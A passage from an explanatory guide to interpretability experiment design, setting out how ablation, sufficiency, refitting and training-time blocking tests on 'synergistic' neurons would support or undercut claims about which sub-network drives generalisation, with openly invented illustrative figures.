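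Finally, the researchers should repeat the procedure on perhaps 20 networks with different starting weights. The selected neurons will differ each time, so the researchers should compare the test results rather than the neurons themselves. Each network counts as one observation, however many neurons or pairs it contains. If synergy made no difference, the synergistic set would do more damage than the typical control in about half of the networks. The chance of this happening in 15 or more of the 20 would be only about 2%.

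### What each result would mean

The figures in this table are also invented. "Necessity" means necessity for unseen pairs unless the table mentions memory.

| Result | Claim it would support | Claim it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity is 0.5, and necessity for memory is 0.05 | The network needs these neurons specifically to generalise | The neurons matter equally for everything the network does |
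| Necessity is 0.5 for both | The network needs these neurons | Their role is specific to generalisation |
| Necessity is 0.02, but 0.5 when backups are ablated too | The neurons belong to a larger group that the network needs | These neurons are irreplaceable |
| Necessity is 0.02, with or without backups | Other neurons are enough for generalisation | The network needs the synergistic neurons |
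| The synergistic set alone scores 92%, and controls score 35% | The set is sufficient, and unusually so | Any 40 neurons would do |
| The synergistic set and the controls all score 92% alone | Many sets are sufficient | The synergistic set is special because it is sufficient |
| Necessity is 0.5 for the synergistic set and for the set chosen by mutual information | Both measures find important neurons | Synergy finds them better |
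| Refitting the output weights raises accuracy from 40% to 98% | The original output weights relied on these neurons | Only these neurons carried the information |
| Blocking the set delays generalisation to step 30,000, compared with 11,000 for controls, and memorisation is on time | The neurons helped the network learn to generalise | Their appearance was only a by-product |
| Generalisation comes at step 11,000 whichever set is blocked | Other neurons can take over during training | Generalisation depended on these particular neurons forming |

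Some of these results can occur together. A network might depend on the synergistic neurons yet recover fully after refitting, which would mean its output weights relied on one of several possible sources of the answer. A set of neurons might also be necessary in the finished network even though blocking it during training had no effect.

Researchers would have to show necessity, sufficiency, specificity and a role in training to support the full claim that a sub-network is responsible for generalisation. Four successes are less likely to occur by chance than one. If researchers instead accepted success on any one of many tests, they would need a stricter threshold for each.

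The positive control shows whether a negative result is informative. If ablating the periodic neurons harms generalisation as expected but ablating the synergistic ones does not, that is good evidence that the synergistic set is not causally responsible for generalisation. If neither ablation harms generalisation, the ablated sets may be too small, or the backups too numerous, for the experiment to detect a generalising sub-network.
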